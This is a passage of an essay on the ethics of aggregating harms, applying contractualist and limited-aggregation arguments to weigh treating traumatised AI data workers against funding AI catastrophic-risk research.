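Full aggregation puts the users first because their total of 1,000 is the largest, while non-aggregation puts the moderator first because the moderator has the strongest single claim. Under limited aggregation, the users' claims don't count, since nobody may leave a stranger with lifelong trauma to avoid a minute's irritation. The labellers' claims do count, assuming that a person may pay to escape two years of depression before paying for a stranger's cure. The labellers then come first, with a total of 300 against the moderator's 100. If only four labellers needed help, their total would be 80 and the moderator would come first. Adding another billion users would matter only under full aggregation.

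### Whether numbers ever count

Under the strict ban on adding, a rescuer has no reason to save five lives rather than one, a consequence most people reject. Lawlor's *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* describes a case of Taurek's in which a supply of a drug can save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. Each of the six would die without it. If the rescuer may compare only one person's claim with another's, David's claim ties with each of the others. Taurek accepted that nothing favours the five, and proposed tossing a coin to give everyone an equal chance.

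Taurek also argued from what people may do for themselves. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, sets out a version in which a rescuer can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. The second stranger would be allowed to save his own arm rather than the first stranger's life. If the rescuer's duty must match his, the rescuer has no duty to save the life. Parfit rejected this match, arguing that a person has a special permission to protect his own arm, which a bystander with nothing to lose doesn't share. Voorhoeve's test uses the same permission, but only to decide which claims to add up.

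Scanlon wanted to justify saving the greater number without adding claims together. Suppose a rescuer can save either one person on one rock or two people on another. If the rescuer saved the one, or tossed a coin, the second of the two could complain that her presence had made no difference, because the rescuer would have done the same without her. Scanlon concluded that her claim should break the tie between the other two people's claims.

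Michael Otsuka, another philosopher, pointed out that this complaint is decisive only when someone else's claim is already on her side. Compared alone with the single person's claim, hers only ties with it. This looks like adding claims together indirectly. Scanlon was never satisfied with his treatment of the problem. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang, 2024) quotes him calling it the part of his book that seemed "least satisfactory".

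Scanlon (2025) has since conceded much of the point. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, he calls it a mistake to have barred adding altogether, because a principle that ignores numbers fails to take everyone's reasons into account. His new argument still starts from individuals. If Ann is on one rock and Ben and Cara are on the other, Ann would like to reject a principle that lets the rescuer save the pair, but she has to consider how rejecting it would affect other people. Her reason to be saved and Ben's counterbalance each other, but Cara's remains, so it would be unreasonable for Ann to reject the principle. Ben can reasonably reject a principle that lets the rescuer save Ann, because Cara's reason already counterbalances Ann's.

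This works neatly only when everyone stands to lose the same thing. When the harms are unequal, Scanlon needs a way to say, for example, how many cases of paraplegia equal one death, and he admits that he has no satisfactory general account of this. He still thinks the rescuer should help Jones at once, but now because a stranger's passing enjoyment isn't relevant to whether to relieve someone's great pain. He now thinks relevance also depends on the decision and on how the people are related. When the station schedules routine maintenance, for example, the viewers' enjoyment and their number do matter. Scanlon, the best-known source of the ban on adding, thus no longer supports a complete ban, and critics of AI priorities who cite the Transmitter Room have a stronger case if they argue for limited aggregation.

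### Speed limits and headaches

Alastair Norcross, a utilitarian, argues that ordinary people already let small benefits outweigh deaths. His main example in *Comparing Harms* (1997) is driving. A lower speed limit would save lives, but most people oppose one because it would make journeys slower. The 1995 repeal of the national 55 mph limit in the United States led to an estimated 12,500 additional deaths over the next ten years. If it is acceptable to let people die so that millions can arrive a little sooner, it is hard to maintain that no number of small benefits can outweigh a death.

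Defenders of limited aggregation can reply that drivers run a small risk for their own convenience. Each driver weighs a burden against a benefit within one life, as Nozick's patient does at the dentist. The reply is weaker for pedestrians and children, who bear some of the risk but benefit less from the speed. It also doesn't excuse production harm, because the benefits of the finished chatbot go mostly to people other than the labellers who read descriptions of abuse.

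In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) gives a tighter argument from two premises. The first is that one person dying is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would probably kill about five of them. The second is that five million people each running this risk is better than all of them having a moderate headache for a day, since most people would accept the small risk of driving to a pharmacy for a painkiller. Together, the premises imply that one person dying is better than five million people having headaches.

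However, the first premise is plausible because of the number of deaths expected in the whole group, and the second because each person faces so little danger. Someone who consistently thinks about the group will hesitate to accept five deaths to prevent headaches, while someone who consistently thinks about each person's danger will find one certain death worse than any number of one-in-a-million risks. Opponents of full aggregation can therefore escape the conclusion, but only by rejecting a premise that most people find obvious.

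### Inconsistent verdicts

Several philosophers object that limited aggregation makes a choice between two groups depend on whether a third could be saved. Voorhoeve gives an example in which a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, and a billion severed fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia, but a finger is too minor to count against a life. A rescuer who can prevent either the paraplegia or the loss of the fingers should save the fingers. If the rescuer could also choose to save a dying person, the fingers no longer count, and the rescuer should prevent the paraplegia, even though this leaves the dying person unsaved.

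Voorhoeve replies that ordinary morality works in the same way. Suppose you have a spare room and decide not to take in an asylum seeker because you value your privacy, which is permissible. An old friend whose hospitality you promised to return then asks to stay. You may not break that promise just to live alone, but you may break it to house the asylum seeker. So the friend's request can justifiably lead you to take in the asylum seeker instead. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, finds replies of this kind convincing.

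Tomlin's own objection concerns groups whose members have claims of different strengths. If a claim counts only when it is close in strength to the strongest claim anywhere in the case, adding someone with the most urgent need can make such a group less worth saving. Suppose that ten severe impairments outweigh one death, ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment, and a mild impairment is too minor to count beside a death. A lifeboat crew is heading for 100 people who face mild impairment, leaving ten who face severe impairment, because the 100 have the larger total. The crew then learns that a dying person is with the 100. The 100 mild claims no longer count, which leaves one death against ten severe impairments, so the crew should turn the boat around.

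Comparing each claim only with claims on the other side avoids that result but produces another. Suppose one dying person's claim is weighed against those of ten people facing severe impairment, and the ten narrowly win. Then one person facing mild impairment joins the dying person's side, and a billion such people join the other. The one added claim counts because nobody on the other side is dying, but the billion don't count because they are compared with a death. The single mild impairment may be enough to change the decision in favour of the smaller group. Tomlin tries two other ways of making the comparison, finds a similar fault in each, and suspects that no version can avoid them all.

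Joe Horton presents a related problem, which he calls a fatal dilemma. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart 2024) restates it with two hospital wards. Ward A holds a dying man and Ward B holds a thousand people about to lose a finger, so the hospital helps Ward A. Then 100 patients about to lose a limb join Ward A, and five more such patients join Ward B. Some versions of limited aggregation first let the five limbs outweigh the dying man's claim, and then let the thousand fingers outweigh the 100 limbs. The hospital would switch to Ward B even though Ward A had gained far more of the new patients. Hart agrees that this would be devastating but thinks a better rule avoids it by matching each claim with the relevant claim closest to it in strength. The five limbs in Ward B then cancel against limbs in Ward A, the dying man's claim remains, and the hospital still helps Ward A.

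Hart shows that the other half of the dilemma is unavoidable. In separate choices, five lost limbs outweigh one death, and a thousand lost fingers outweigh 100 cases of paraplegia. But when the two losing groups share one ward and the two winning groups share another, Hart's rule favours the ward with the death and the paraplegia. The paraplegia now cancels the lost limbs, and nothing is left to outweigh the death because lost fingers don't count against a death.

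Hart defends this result by comparing it to football, in which a team with the better player in every position can still lose to one that plays well together. Claims interact too, because a death makes a lost finger irrelevant. Horton's original 2018 paper had objected that, on such a view, whom to rescue could depend on whether someone's arms are long enough to reach two pairs of buttons at once. Hart thinks reach is irrelevant, and that two choices should be treated as one only when making the first limits what is possible in the second. According to Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio* (2021), similar trouble arises when people make several choices over time, even without risk. Wu blames the principles that critics use to link those choices, not limited aggregation itself.

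These replies save limited aggregation from contradiction, but they make it harder to use. Real groups of beneficiaries nearly always include people with claims of different strengths. Some data workers have PTSD, others are exhausted, and a foundation's grants all compete for one budget. A funder applying the rule would have to decide which grants to consider together and how to match the claims, and the answer could change who gets help. Full aggregation avoids these problems, but it implies leaving Jones in the transmitter room.

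### Counting everyone equally

Utilitarians also deny that adding harms together disrespects separate persons. They give everyone's wellbeing equal weight, regardless of rank, nationality or closeness to the decision-maker. On their view, refusing to add overlooks people. If a rescuer prevents one death and leaves a million people to become paralysed, following a rule that would favour preventing the death however many people faced paralysis, then almost all of the million made no difference to the decision.

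The philosopher Thomas Nagel, whom Voorhoeve quotes, considered two methods, one that combines everyone's interests into a single total and one that stays closer to each individual's point of view. He thought that both "count everyone fully and equally", and he expected a plausible morality to show the influence of both. Voorhoeve designed his rule to combine them.

The utilitarian reply answers the charge that adding treats people as mere containers for wellbeing, but it doesn't give the rescuer a justification to offer Jones. He may accept that he counted for one and still ask why he should be left in agony to prevent a billion trivial losses. Giving extra weight to the worst off, which a later section examines, doesn't remove the difficulty either. It raises the number of viewers needed to outweigh him, but a large enough number still would. The case for limits on adding therefore rests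 less on the fact that people are separate than on the conviction that Jones must come first and the contractualist explanation of why.

### Why catastrophe is different

In the examples that make adding up harms look wrong, one person faces something terrible and the others each face something minor, such as a headache or missing fifteen minutes of a football match. Some choices about AI have this form. For example, a company might expose a few dozen labellers to descriptions of torture so that millions of users get slightly smoother conversations. It can't easily justify this to the labellers by citing the total benefit to users.

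A catastrophe would kill its victims, and a claim to be saved from death is stronger than a labeller's claim to five more years of health. Suppose a funder could either cure 100 workers or save 800 people who would otherwise certainly die. All three rules would favour saving the 800, and non-aggregation would favour saving even one of them over curing the workers. The objection therefore applies to Grant B only if critics add that the grant is not certain to save anyone. It lowers each person's chance of dying by one in ten million. How a funder should judge risk determines whether this gives 8 billion people a trivial claim each or gives a very strong claim to those who would die.

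## Small chances of catastrophe weighed against certain harm

All three rules for competing claims depend on how strong each person's claim is. This strength is easy to judge when a rescuer knows what everyone will gain or lose. When help only changes the odds, philosophers measure it from one of two standpoints.

From the ex ante standpoint, claims are based on each person's prospects before the outcome is known. They belong to particular people, whom the decision-maker could in principle list by name, and each claim is as strong as the difference the choice makes to that person's expected wellbeing. From the ex post standpoint, claims are based on the harms people would suffer in the possible outcomes. They belong to people identified by what happens to them, such as "whoever would die without the vaccine", even if nobody can yet say who that is. Each claim is as strong as the full harm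 weighted by the probability that the choice would prevent it.

Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, adapts an example from Norman Daniels in which the ex ante and ex post standpoints lead to different conclusions. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five doses of a medicine. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them will catch the disease, and one dose each would protect them all. Ex ante, Bernard's claim is by far the strongest, because he faces near-certain death and each of the others faces a one-in-five risk. Ex post, there is one death on each side, so the claims are equally strong. If there were only a 60% chance that one of the five would fall ill, the ex post claim against death on their side would be reduced by 40%.

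Heikkinen prefers the ex ante standpoint because of a case based on the philosopher Johann Frick's work. A million children will die unless they all get one of two vaccines. The first fails 1% of the time, so 10,000 children will die, and nobody knows which. The second always works against the disease but kills the 10,000 children who carry a known gene. The death toll is the same, so the two programmes look identical ex post, yet the first seems clearly better. The ex ante standpoint explains this, because some children face certain death under the second programme, while no child's risk is above 1% under the first. Bernard's case supports the opposing view, because it makes it hard to dismiss a death that is sure to happen just because nobody can name the victim.

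### Ten patients or 100 million people

Curran argues that funders who reject full aggregation don't need to settle this dispute before judging work on catastrophic risk, because both standpoints lead to the same answer. In her main case, a philanthropist named Arthur can either pay to treat ten patients or fund AI security research. The patients will certainly die without treatment and almost certainly live with it. The research would help a country of 100 million people that faces a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all. Arthur's donation would halve that risk, reducing expected deaths from 100 to 50. The research would therefore save 50 lives in expectation, compared with ten for the treatment.

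Ex ante, treatment lowers each patient's chance of dying by almost 100 percentage points, while research lowers each citizen's by 0.00005 percentage points. A patient's claim is therefore about two million times as strong as a citizen's. Non-aggregation favours the patients. Limited aggregation does too, unless the citizens' claims are strong enough to be weighed against the patients'.

To show that they aren't, Curran applies Voorhoeve's test of what people may do for themselves. Harry sees a child choking across a dangerous road, with nobody else around to help. If he crosses, there is a very small chance that a car will kill him, but most people think he must cross anyway. Since Harry may not put his own tiny risk ahead of the child's life, Curran concludes that a claim to escape a tiny risk of death doesn't count against a claim to escape a large one. She adds that nobody would experience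 the sum of 100 million slight improvements in prospects.

However, Harry's case doesn't show that tiny risks never add up. Full aggregation also implies that he should cross, because a child's likely death outweighs a tiny risk to one man. If saving the child required all 100 million citizens to run a risk of five in ten million each, about 50 would die, and it is far from obvious that they would have to accept this.

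The case for the research looks stronger from the ex post standpoint, where it doesn't matter that nobody can name the 50 people. It would be stronger if each citizen's risk were independent of everyone else's. The number of deaths would then almost always fall between about 70 and 130 without the research and between about 30 and 70 with it. Arthur could truthfully tell the patients that treating them would mean letting about 50 other people die.

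But an AI catastrophe of this kind kills everyone or no one, so there is no outcome in which 50 people die. Even without the research, the chance that nobody dies is 99.9999%. Ex post, then, there are 100 million claims against death in favour of the research, each reduced by 99.99995%, and the patients have ten claims at almost full strength. Arthur can't justify abandoning the patients by pointing to people who would otherwise die, because he is almost certain that nobody would.

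The order of the arithmetic matters. Someone who accepts full aggregation can add up 100 million deaths first and then discount the total by its probability, which gives the equivalent of about 50 deaths. Curran thinks that anyone sceptical of aggregation has to discount each claim first, and then ask whether it is strong enough to count. After that discount, every claim on the research side is negligible.

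It follows that two projects with the same expected death toll can deserve different treatment, and Curran accepts this. On her view, an expected total has no moral importance of its own. It is useful when it tracks what will probably happen, and so what a decision-maker can say to the people who lose out. It doesn't track this when either many people will die or none will.

A high risk of catastrophe doesn't justify funding the research either. If the country faced a 10% risk and Arthur's money lowered it by the same five in ten million, each citizen's claim would be almost exactly as weak. Curran leaves open whether people in such serious danger deserve some extra weight because they are expected to be badly off. Her argument is mainly about how little a donor can change, so rebutting it would take evidence that a particular project would greatly reduce the danger, rather than evidence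 that the danger is large.

### Malaria nets and extinction

Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author, writing for Rethink Priorities, use ex ante contractualism to compare work on extinction risk with bed nets that protect people from malaria.

1. As in the transmitter room, contractualism favours preventing a few certain, grave harms over any number of tiny ones.
2. Chances of harm work in the same way. Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people have a 1% chance each. Removing the risk to the 200 would prevent two expected deaths, and removing Amy's would prevent half of one. Amy should probably still come first, because her claim is so much stronger than anyone else's.
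3. Bed nets reduce some people's chance of dying by much more than extinction-risk work reduces anybody's.

The third step is an empirical claim. Paying for nets lowers each recipient's risk of death only slightly, since none of them was certain to die without one. Fischer and the co-author argue that this reduction is still far larger than a project on extinction risk could achieve, because a common assumption is that such efforts cut the risk by one in 10,000. Counting future people doesn't help the case for these projects, because the same two parents could have had a vast number of different children, so any particular future person is extremely unlikely ever to exist.

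Fischer and a co-author concede that safety work beats bed nets even under contractualism if the risk of extinction from AI is high enough and donors can reduce it by enough. The danger would have to be near enough to threaten people already alive. They note that forecasts for the next few decades vary enormously, and they doubt that most people should accept figures high enough to favor safety work.

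The margin may be narrower than they imply. If every thousand nets prevent one death, a net lowers its owner's risk by one in 1,000, only ten times the one-in-10,000 cut they mention for extinction-risk work. Amy's risk is 50 times as high as the others', and they accept that saving 1,000 people from a 49% risk could be better than saving one person from a 50% risk. A tenfold difference falls between those two cases, and they don't say where between them a claim stops counting. An AI safety project that really cut near-term risk by one in 10,000 would therefore have a respectable case under limited aggregation, but Grant B achieves only a thousandth of that cut.

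### The two grants, person by person

Each person's ex ante claim is the earlier total for Grant A or B divided by the number of people affected. For simplicity, these figures give no extra weight to people who are badly off.

| | Grant A: each worker | Grant B: each living person |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years at stake | 5 | 40 |
| Change in probability | 50 percentage points | 0.00001 percentage points |
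| Expected gain | 2.5 years | 0.000004 years, or about 2 minutes |
| Number of people | 200 | 8 billion |
| Total | 500 years | 32,000 years |

A worker's claim on Grant A is 625,000 times as strong as anyone's claim on Grant B. The claims would be equal if Grant B lowered each person's risk of death by 6.25 percentage points, since 6.25% of 40 years is 2.5 years. Non-aggregation therefore favours Grant A. Limited aggregation does too, assuming that nobody may leave a stranger with years of trauma to gain two minutes of expected life.

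Counting future people doesn't change this result. It raised Grant B's lead from 64 times to about 8 million times, but only by adding beneficiaries, not by strengthening any single person's claim. Curran grants that future people have the same kind of claims as people alive now, to show that the argument doesn't depend on dismissing them. This is a considerable advantage for critics of longtermism, who can reject its conclusions without saying that future people matter less.

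The ex post standpoint also favours Grant A. If the workers' recoveries are independent, the funder can be confident that about 100 of the 200 will recover because of the grant, each gaining five years. The other side has 8 billion claims to 40 years of life, each reduced by 99.99999%.

That result depends entirely on the deaths being all-or-nothing. A flaw in a medical chatbot could give each of 8 billion users an independent one-in-ten-million chance of receiving fatal advice. A grant to fix it would save about 800 people, and ex post all three rules would rank it above Grant A. Grant B reduces each person's risk by the same amount and saves the same expected number of lives, but it ranks below Grant A. Anyone who relies on the ex post standpoint must accept that preventing scattered deaths from faulty chatbots can take priority over preventing an equal expected number of deaths in a catastrophe.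 This is hard to explain to the people at risk, since each of them faces the same danger in both cases.

### A single grant or a whole programme

Grant B is one small part of a worldwide effort, which as a whole might achieve much more than the grant does alone. Suppose that all work on AI safety would together halve the 10% risk of catastrophe. Each living person's chance of dying would fall by five percentage points, which is worth two years of expected life. That is close enough to a worker's 2.5 years to count under limited aggregation, and 8 billion such claims come to 16 billion years. Even treating all 100,000 workers would restore only 250,000 years, so limited aggregation favours the safety work. Non-aggregation still narrowly favours the workers, and would do so unless safety work cut the risk by more than 6.25 percentage points.

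The ranking under limited aggregation thus reverses when the funder judges all the grants together instead of one alone, even though the facts are the same. So critics and defenders both need to justify their choice to judge the grants separately or together.

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran gives a strong reason to look at programmes. In Curran's example, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing the 10 million residents of a city. A government can pay either for engineering work that removes the danger or for treatment that saves Donald, who is dying. The engineering saves 5,000 lives in expectation, and most people think a government should be allowed to fund it. Yet either all the residents die or none do, and each resident's risk is small, so both standpoints seem to favour Donald. Curran admits that contractualists would find this conclusion hard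 to accept.

Her solution is to judge disaster prevention as a whole. A single project is like one ticket in a lottery whose prize is 100,000 lives, so it shouldn't be expected to save anyone. But a government that protects enough places against floods, earthquakes and eruptions can reasonably expect to save people. Ex post, those people's claims are then almost at full strength. Under limited aggregation, even a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives could qualify, because a claim against death is still strong when reduced by 30%.

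Curran thinks work on catastrophic risk can't use this defence, because each project has so small an effect that a programme would need an impractical number of them. The invented figures support this. If every dollar worked as well as Grant B's, halving the risk would take 500,000 such grants, or $500 billion. Even a programme that removed the entire 10% risk would have a 90% chance of saving nobody, because the catastrophe probably wasn't going to happen. This differs from protecting many cities from volcanoes, where some eruptions are bound to occur, because humanity can go extinct only once.

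This is a real difference, but it isn't clear why it should matter to the people at risk. A resident of the volcano city faces the same danger, and gains the same protection, whether or not the government also protects other cities. If morality requires a justification to each person separately, her claim shouldn't become stronger because strangers also live near volcanoes.

Curran offers another distinction, which can be applied to single projects. Engineers know how to make buildings withstand earthquakes, and the only doubt is whether an earthquake will come. Over a long enough period one probably will, so the chance that the work saves lives keeps rising. With the far future, she argues, the doubt is whether anything people do now will work at all, and waiting longer doesn't reduce it. Some AI safety work might resemble earthquake protection. The value of a safeguard that reliably shut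 down a dangerous system would depend mainly on how likely such a system was to appear, whereas the value of research with no clear route to a safeguard would also depend on whether it worked at all.

Curran also points out a serious fault in judging whole programmes. A funder can add a useless project to a justified programme, and the enlarged programme will still pass the test as long as it still saves lives and the extra project doesn't take money from people with equally strong claims. The useless project then counts as justified only because it is part of the programme. Similarly, a funder can't defend Grant B by citing the two years that the whole programme gives each person, because the grant adds only two minutes if the rest of the programme will go ahead anyway.

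Programme-level judgement also doesn't necessarily leave the workers with nothing. At Grant A's price of $5,000 each, treating all 100,000 would cost $500 million, a thousandth of the $500 billion. Taking that money from the safety programme would reduce each living person's expected life by 0.002 years, or about 17 hours. That loss is unlikely to be large enough to weigh against a worker's 2.5 years. A funder applying limited aggregation here could therefore support the safety programme and still set aside a thousandth of its budget for treatment.

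The same reasoning applies to the next thousandth. Other people will have strong claims, and if the funder pays for their treatment, everyone else will again lose only 17 hours. After a thousand such decisions the safety programme is gone and 8 billion people have each lost two years. A funder applying limited aggregation would have rejected that result if it had considered all the decisions at once. Neither the single grant nor the whole budget is an arbitrary unit, since a donor with $1 million controls one grant and a government sets a whole budget. But a funder can't use limited aggregation to decide when to stop if it supports each grant and opposes their combined result.

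The same problem arises in simpler cases. Most people think it is wrong to cure many headaches instead of saving a life, but acceptable to expose someone to a tiny risk of death to cure that person's headache. Dougherty (2013) argues in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* that these beliefs are inconsistent, because somebody who keeps taking the tiny risk will probably cause a death eventually. Wu answers that critics are wrong to link separate choices in this way. The funder who gives up one thousandth at a time could be defended in the same way, by denying that each decision has to be consistent with the rest, but that is awkward advice for a foundation that makes grants every year.

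Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, makes a related point against ex post theories. He argues that it is fine to act in one person's expected interests, and that many such acts may together amount to acting on a group, so it must also be fine to do what is best in expectation for everybody in the group. If a vaccine against a serious but non-fatal disease carries an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, giving it to 100 million children might be in every child's interest beforehand, although about 100 of them will die. Ex post theories seem to forbid this programme while allowing a doctor to vaccinate any one child. Hare's argument doesn't settle Arthur's choice, since neither of his options is best for everybody, but it weakens the ex post half of Curran's case and leaves her relying more on the ex ante half.

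### Whether tiny risks of death can count

The most direct way to defend catastrophic-risk work within limited aggregation is for a funder to check whether the harms are similar in kind before, rather than after, reducing each claim for its improbability. Death in an AI catastrophe is as bad as death from disease, so the citizens' claims would count, and after the reduction they would outweigh the patients' claims by 50 to 10.

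Curran replies with the example of a new flight path that would make many journeys much shorter but cross an island whose one inhabitant would face a tiny chance of being killed by a falling plane. If the authorities compared the harms without discounting them by their probability, the passengers' convenience wouldn't count against his death. They would have to ban the route however small the risk, and the same rule would forbid most of modern life.

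However, Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, shows how to allow the flights and still count the citizens' claims. Francis separates two things that "strength" usually covers. How bad the harm would be if it happened determines whether a claim counts, while the expected loss, which also reflects the harm's probability, determines whether it can disqualify someone else's claim. The islander's claim always counts because he might die, but his death is too improbable for his claim to disqualify the passengers' claims, which together outweigh it. In Arthur's case, the citizens' claims count for the same reason, and the research takes priority.

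Francis also gives a positive argument that small risks of death must count. A lottery will pick 800 of New York's eight million people to die, and a rescuer can save either those 800 or one Californian named Ted. Each New Yorker's risk is only one in 10,000, so a strict ex ante view favours Ted, which Francis considers plainly false. The New Yorkers' small risks must therefore count against Ted's certain death. If the risks are instead linked, so that there is a one-in-10,000 chance that all eight million die and otherwise nobody does, each person's risk stays the same. The New Yorkers' claims must then still count, provided that the relevance of a person's claim can't depend on what happens to other people's claims. The rescuer should protect the New Yorkers rather than save 100 Texans from certain death, because the expected number of deaths in New York is 800.

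This reply is powerful because it relies on the critics' own principle, that morality must consider each person's claim separately, and that principle gives no basis for Curran's distinction between independent and all-or-nothing deaths. A committed defender of the ex ante standpoint can still avoid the conclusion by saving Ted, but few people would want to. Under Francis's rule, Grant B beats Grant A by 32,000 years to 500, as it did under full aggregation.

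The rule also has an uncomfortable implication. Suppose one Californian, chosen at random, will die unless a rescuer lets everyone in Texas have a migraine. Under the rule, no particular Californian has a strong claim, so the migraines count, and if there are enough of them the rescuer should prevent them and let the Californian die. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues from cases involving risk that no form of limited aggregation can be adequate. As Francis reports the objection, it would be bizarre to put a known person's life ahead of any number of trivial harms but let trivial harms outweigh the life of someone not yet identified.

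In reply, Francis points to in-flight entertainment. On a rough calculation, pollution from making these systems may kill between 100 and 330 people a year, yet it isn't obvious that airlines must do without them. If making them killed a few known people with a rare allergy, the case for stopping would seem much stronger. Perhaps ordinary morality does distinguish small risks spread over many people from certain death for a few. But the same distinction could be used against data workers. If a labelling job gave each of 100,000 people a very small chance of a breakdown, the convenience of enough chatbot users could outweigh the breakdowns, because no single worker would have a strong claim beforehand. Critics who want to protect workers by limiting how harms and benefits are added up across people therefore have reason to be wary of Francis's version of those limits.

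Heikkinen thinks longtermists should argue against limits on adding up benefits across people instead of trying to accommodate them. In Heikkinen's example, Sarah has $1 million to give either to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to very poor families, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety. The cash would certainly help about a thousand households, while the research would have a tiny chance of greatly helping an enormous number of future people. Heikkinen argues that the most plausible anti-aggregative views, which set such limits, imply that Sarah should choose GiveDirectly, and that longtermists who revised their position to fit these views would struggle to find any real project to support. Heikkinen considers reducing extinction risk, in particular, too central to longtermism to give up.

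But Heikkinen adds a condition that limits how much Sarah's case helps critics. Absolute priority for known beneficiaries would mean sacrificing any number of unknown people to save one known person, so Heikkinen follows Frick in treating individual claims as only part of what makes an act right. On this view, the cash should take priority only if the research's expected value isn't overwhelmingly larger. A funder who holds it might still choose Grant A if Grant B's expected value were 64 times as large. That choice would be much harder if it were 8 million times as large, the ratio that includes future people, so the size of the future still matters.

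Curran acknowledges that her argument may not refute catastrophic-risk work. It can also be read as further evidence that theories which restrict adding up harms are too insensitive to what is at stake. Her reasoning would also rule out much ordinary work on natural disasters, which is why the volcano example matters so much. She finds it plausible both that a bystander must save one man's life even if this delays a trainload of passengers, and that people may at least work on catastrophic risks. She suspects no moral theory can consistently allow both.

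### Whom the argument favours

Even if every step succeeds, the argument favours whoever has the most at stake and can most reliably be helped, and these need not be data workers. If each of Arthur's ten patients would gain 40 years from treatment, a patient's claim is 16 times as strong as a worker's claim to 2.5 years. Non-aggregation would then prefer the patients to Grant A. Limited aggregation would favour the workers, by 500 years to 400, if a claim to 2.5 years is large enough to count against a claim to 40, and would otherwise favour the patients.

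Bed nets also score poorly on this measure. If a net has a one-in-1,000 chance of saving a child who would live another 60 years, the child's ex ante claim is worth about 22 days of life, far less than a worker's. So contractualism doesn't simply endorse the usual global health charities over AI safety, and Rethink Priorities doesn't claim that it does. A strict ex ante funder would look for treatments that reliably rescue particular people from death or severe illness. Some moderators with severe trauma might qualify, but an exhausted, underpaid image annotator would usually rank below a stranger with a curable fatal disease.

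Like the original formula, these calculations leave out who caused the harm. Critics who think the AI industry should put data workers ahead of other people in equal or greater need must base their argument on what the industry did to those workers.

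## Whether identified, present victims have stronger claims

Comparing claims one at a time put the workers ahead of catastrophic risk because each worker had far more to gain. Another common argument for the same ranking is simpler. The moderators suing in Nairobi have names and medical diagnoses, while the victims of an AI catastrophe are hypothetical. That contrast runs together four properties a victim might have:

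- Known: somebody could say now who the victim is.
- Alive now.
- Certain: without help, this person will almost surely suffer the harm.
- Already harmed: the injury has happened, though its effects may continue.

| | Known | Alive now | Certain to suffer harm | Already harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators suing today | Yes | Yes | Yes, for those who will stay ill without treatment | Yes, on the medical evidence |
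| Data workers hired next year | No | Yes | Some of them, but no particular person | No |
| Everyone alive who might die in an AI catastrophe | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| People not yet born | No | No | No | No |

The moderators have all four properties, so their case can't show which one matters. The middle rows are more useful. The victims of a catastrophe that killed everybody can be identified in advance, so the only doubt is whether it will happen. Some of next year's data workers who label graphic material will very probably become ill, but nobody can say which. Philosophers call people in this position statistical victims. A funder who simply preferred known victims might therefore put people threatened by catastrophe ahead of next year's data workers.

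### The rule of rescue

*Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) describes a general tendency to help identified people at high risk more readily than unidentified people who will suffer similar harm. One result is that societies favour treatment over prevention. After a mine in Chile collapsed in August 2010, the government spent between $10 million and $20 million rescuing 33 miners, or roughly $300,000 to $600,000 each, although cheaper safety measures had not been taken.

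The medical ethicist Albert Jonsen named this impulse the rule of rescue in 1986. In a passage quoted in *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*, he wrote that the imminence of death "demands that we rescue the doomed", but he also feared that the demand was becoming a compulsion. When officials in the US state of Oregon ranked health services by cost-effectiveness alone, they had to reorder the list substantially because policymakers and the public wanted potentially life-saving treatments, such as appendectomies, to rank higher.

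Verweij (2015), in *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue*, describes the rule as the claim that saving people in need here and now may justify heavy spending, even when the same money would clearly prevent many more deaths. Enzyme treatment for some rare inherited diseases, for example, can cost up to €350,000 per patient per year. With a fixed budget, following the rule means more people die, so its defenders have to explain why that is acceptable.

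Byrne (2025) argues in *Saving and Letting Live* that saving someone differs morally from merely letting that person live, and he uses this difference to explain why failing to rescue a drowning child feels different from failing to donate $4,000. If he is right, rescue feels compelling partly because of what the rescuer does, whether or not the victim is identified.

### Trapped miners and mine safety

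In *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, Stefánsson imagines that a mine has collapsed on one miner, who will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could instead pay for safety measures that lower the risk of death for 100 other miners by one percentage point each. Either choice saves about one life in expectation.

Johann Frick, whose vaccine case appeared in the discussion of risk, would compare the miners' claims in pairs. The trapped miner's survival depends almost entirely on the rescue, while no one else's chance of survival would rise by more than one percentage point under the alternative. Since Frick doubts that the 100 weaker claims can together outweigh a much stronger one, he concludes that the owner should pay for the rescue. The owner could justify that choice to each of the 100, but couldn't justify the alternative to the trapped miner.

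By itself, this reasoning favours the trapped miner however many lives the safety measures would save. It would favour him even if the measures lowered the risk of death for 10 million miners by ten percentage points each, saving a million lives in expectation. Frick agrees that this would be wrong, so he treats the comparison of claims as one reason, based on fairness, that the wellbeing of enough other people can override. Stefánsson objects that Frick gives no principled way to weigh the two.

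Norman Daniels makes a more modest claim, quoted by Stefánsson, that "Risk concentration may matter morally in breaking ties but not do more". The trapped miner is worse off than the others because so much risk is concentrated on him, but Daniels would still choose the safety measures if they lowered each miner's risk by 1.0001 points.

Stefánsson seeks a middle position by giving survival chances a decreasing marginal value, so that raising someone's chance of survival from 10% to 20% does more good than raising it from 80% to 90%. He illustrates this by valuing each chance at its square root. Rescuing the trapped miner raises his chance from 0 to 1, which adds a value of 1. If the other miners already have an 80% chance, raising it by one percentage point adds √0.81 − √0.80, or about 0.0056, for each of them. For 100 miners that totals about 0.56, so the rescue does more good.

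| Safety measures | Lives saved in expectation | Frick's comparison of claims alone | Daniels's tie-breaker | Square-root value of chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 miners, 1 point each | 1 | Rescue | Rescue | Rescue, 1 to 0.56 |
| 150 miners, 1 point each | 1.5 | Rescue | Safety | Rescue, 1 to 0.84 |
| 10 million miners, 10 points each | 1 million | Rescue | Safety | Safety, about 540,000 to 1 |

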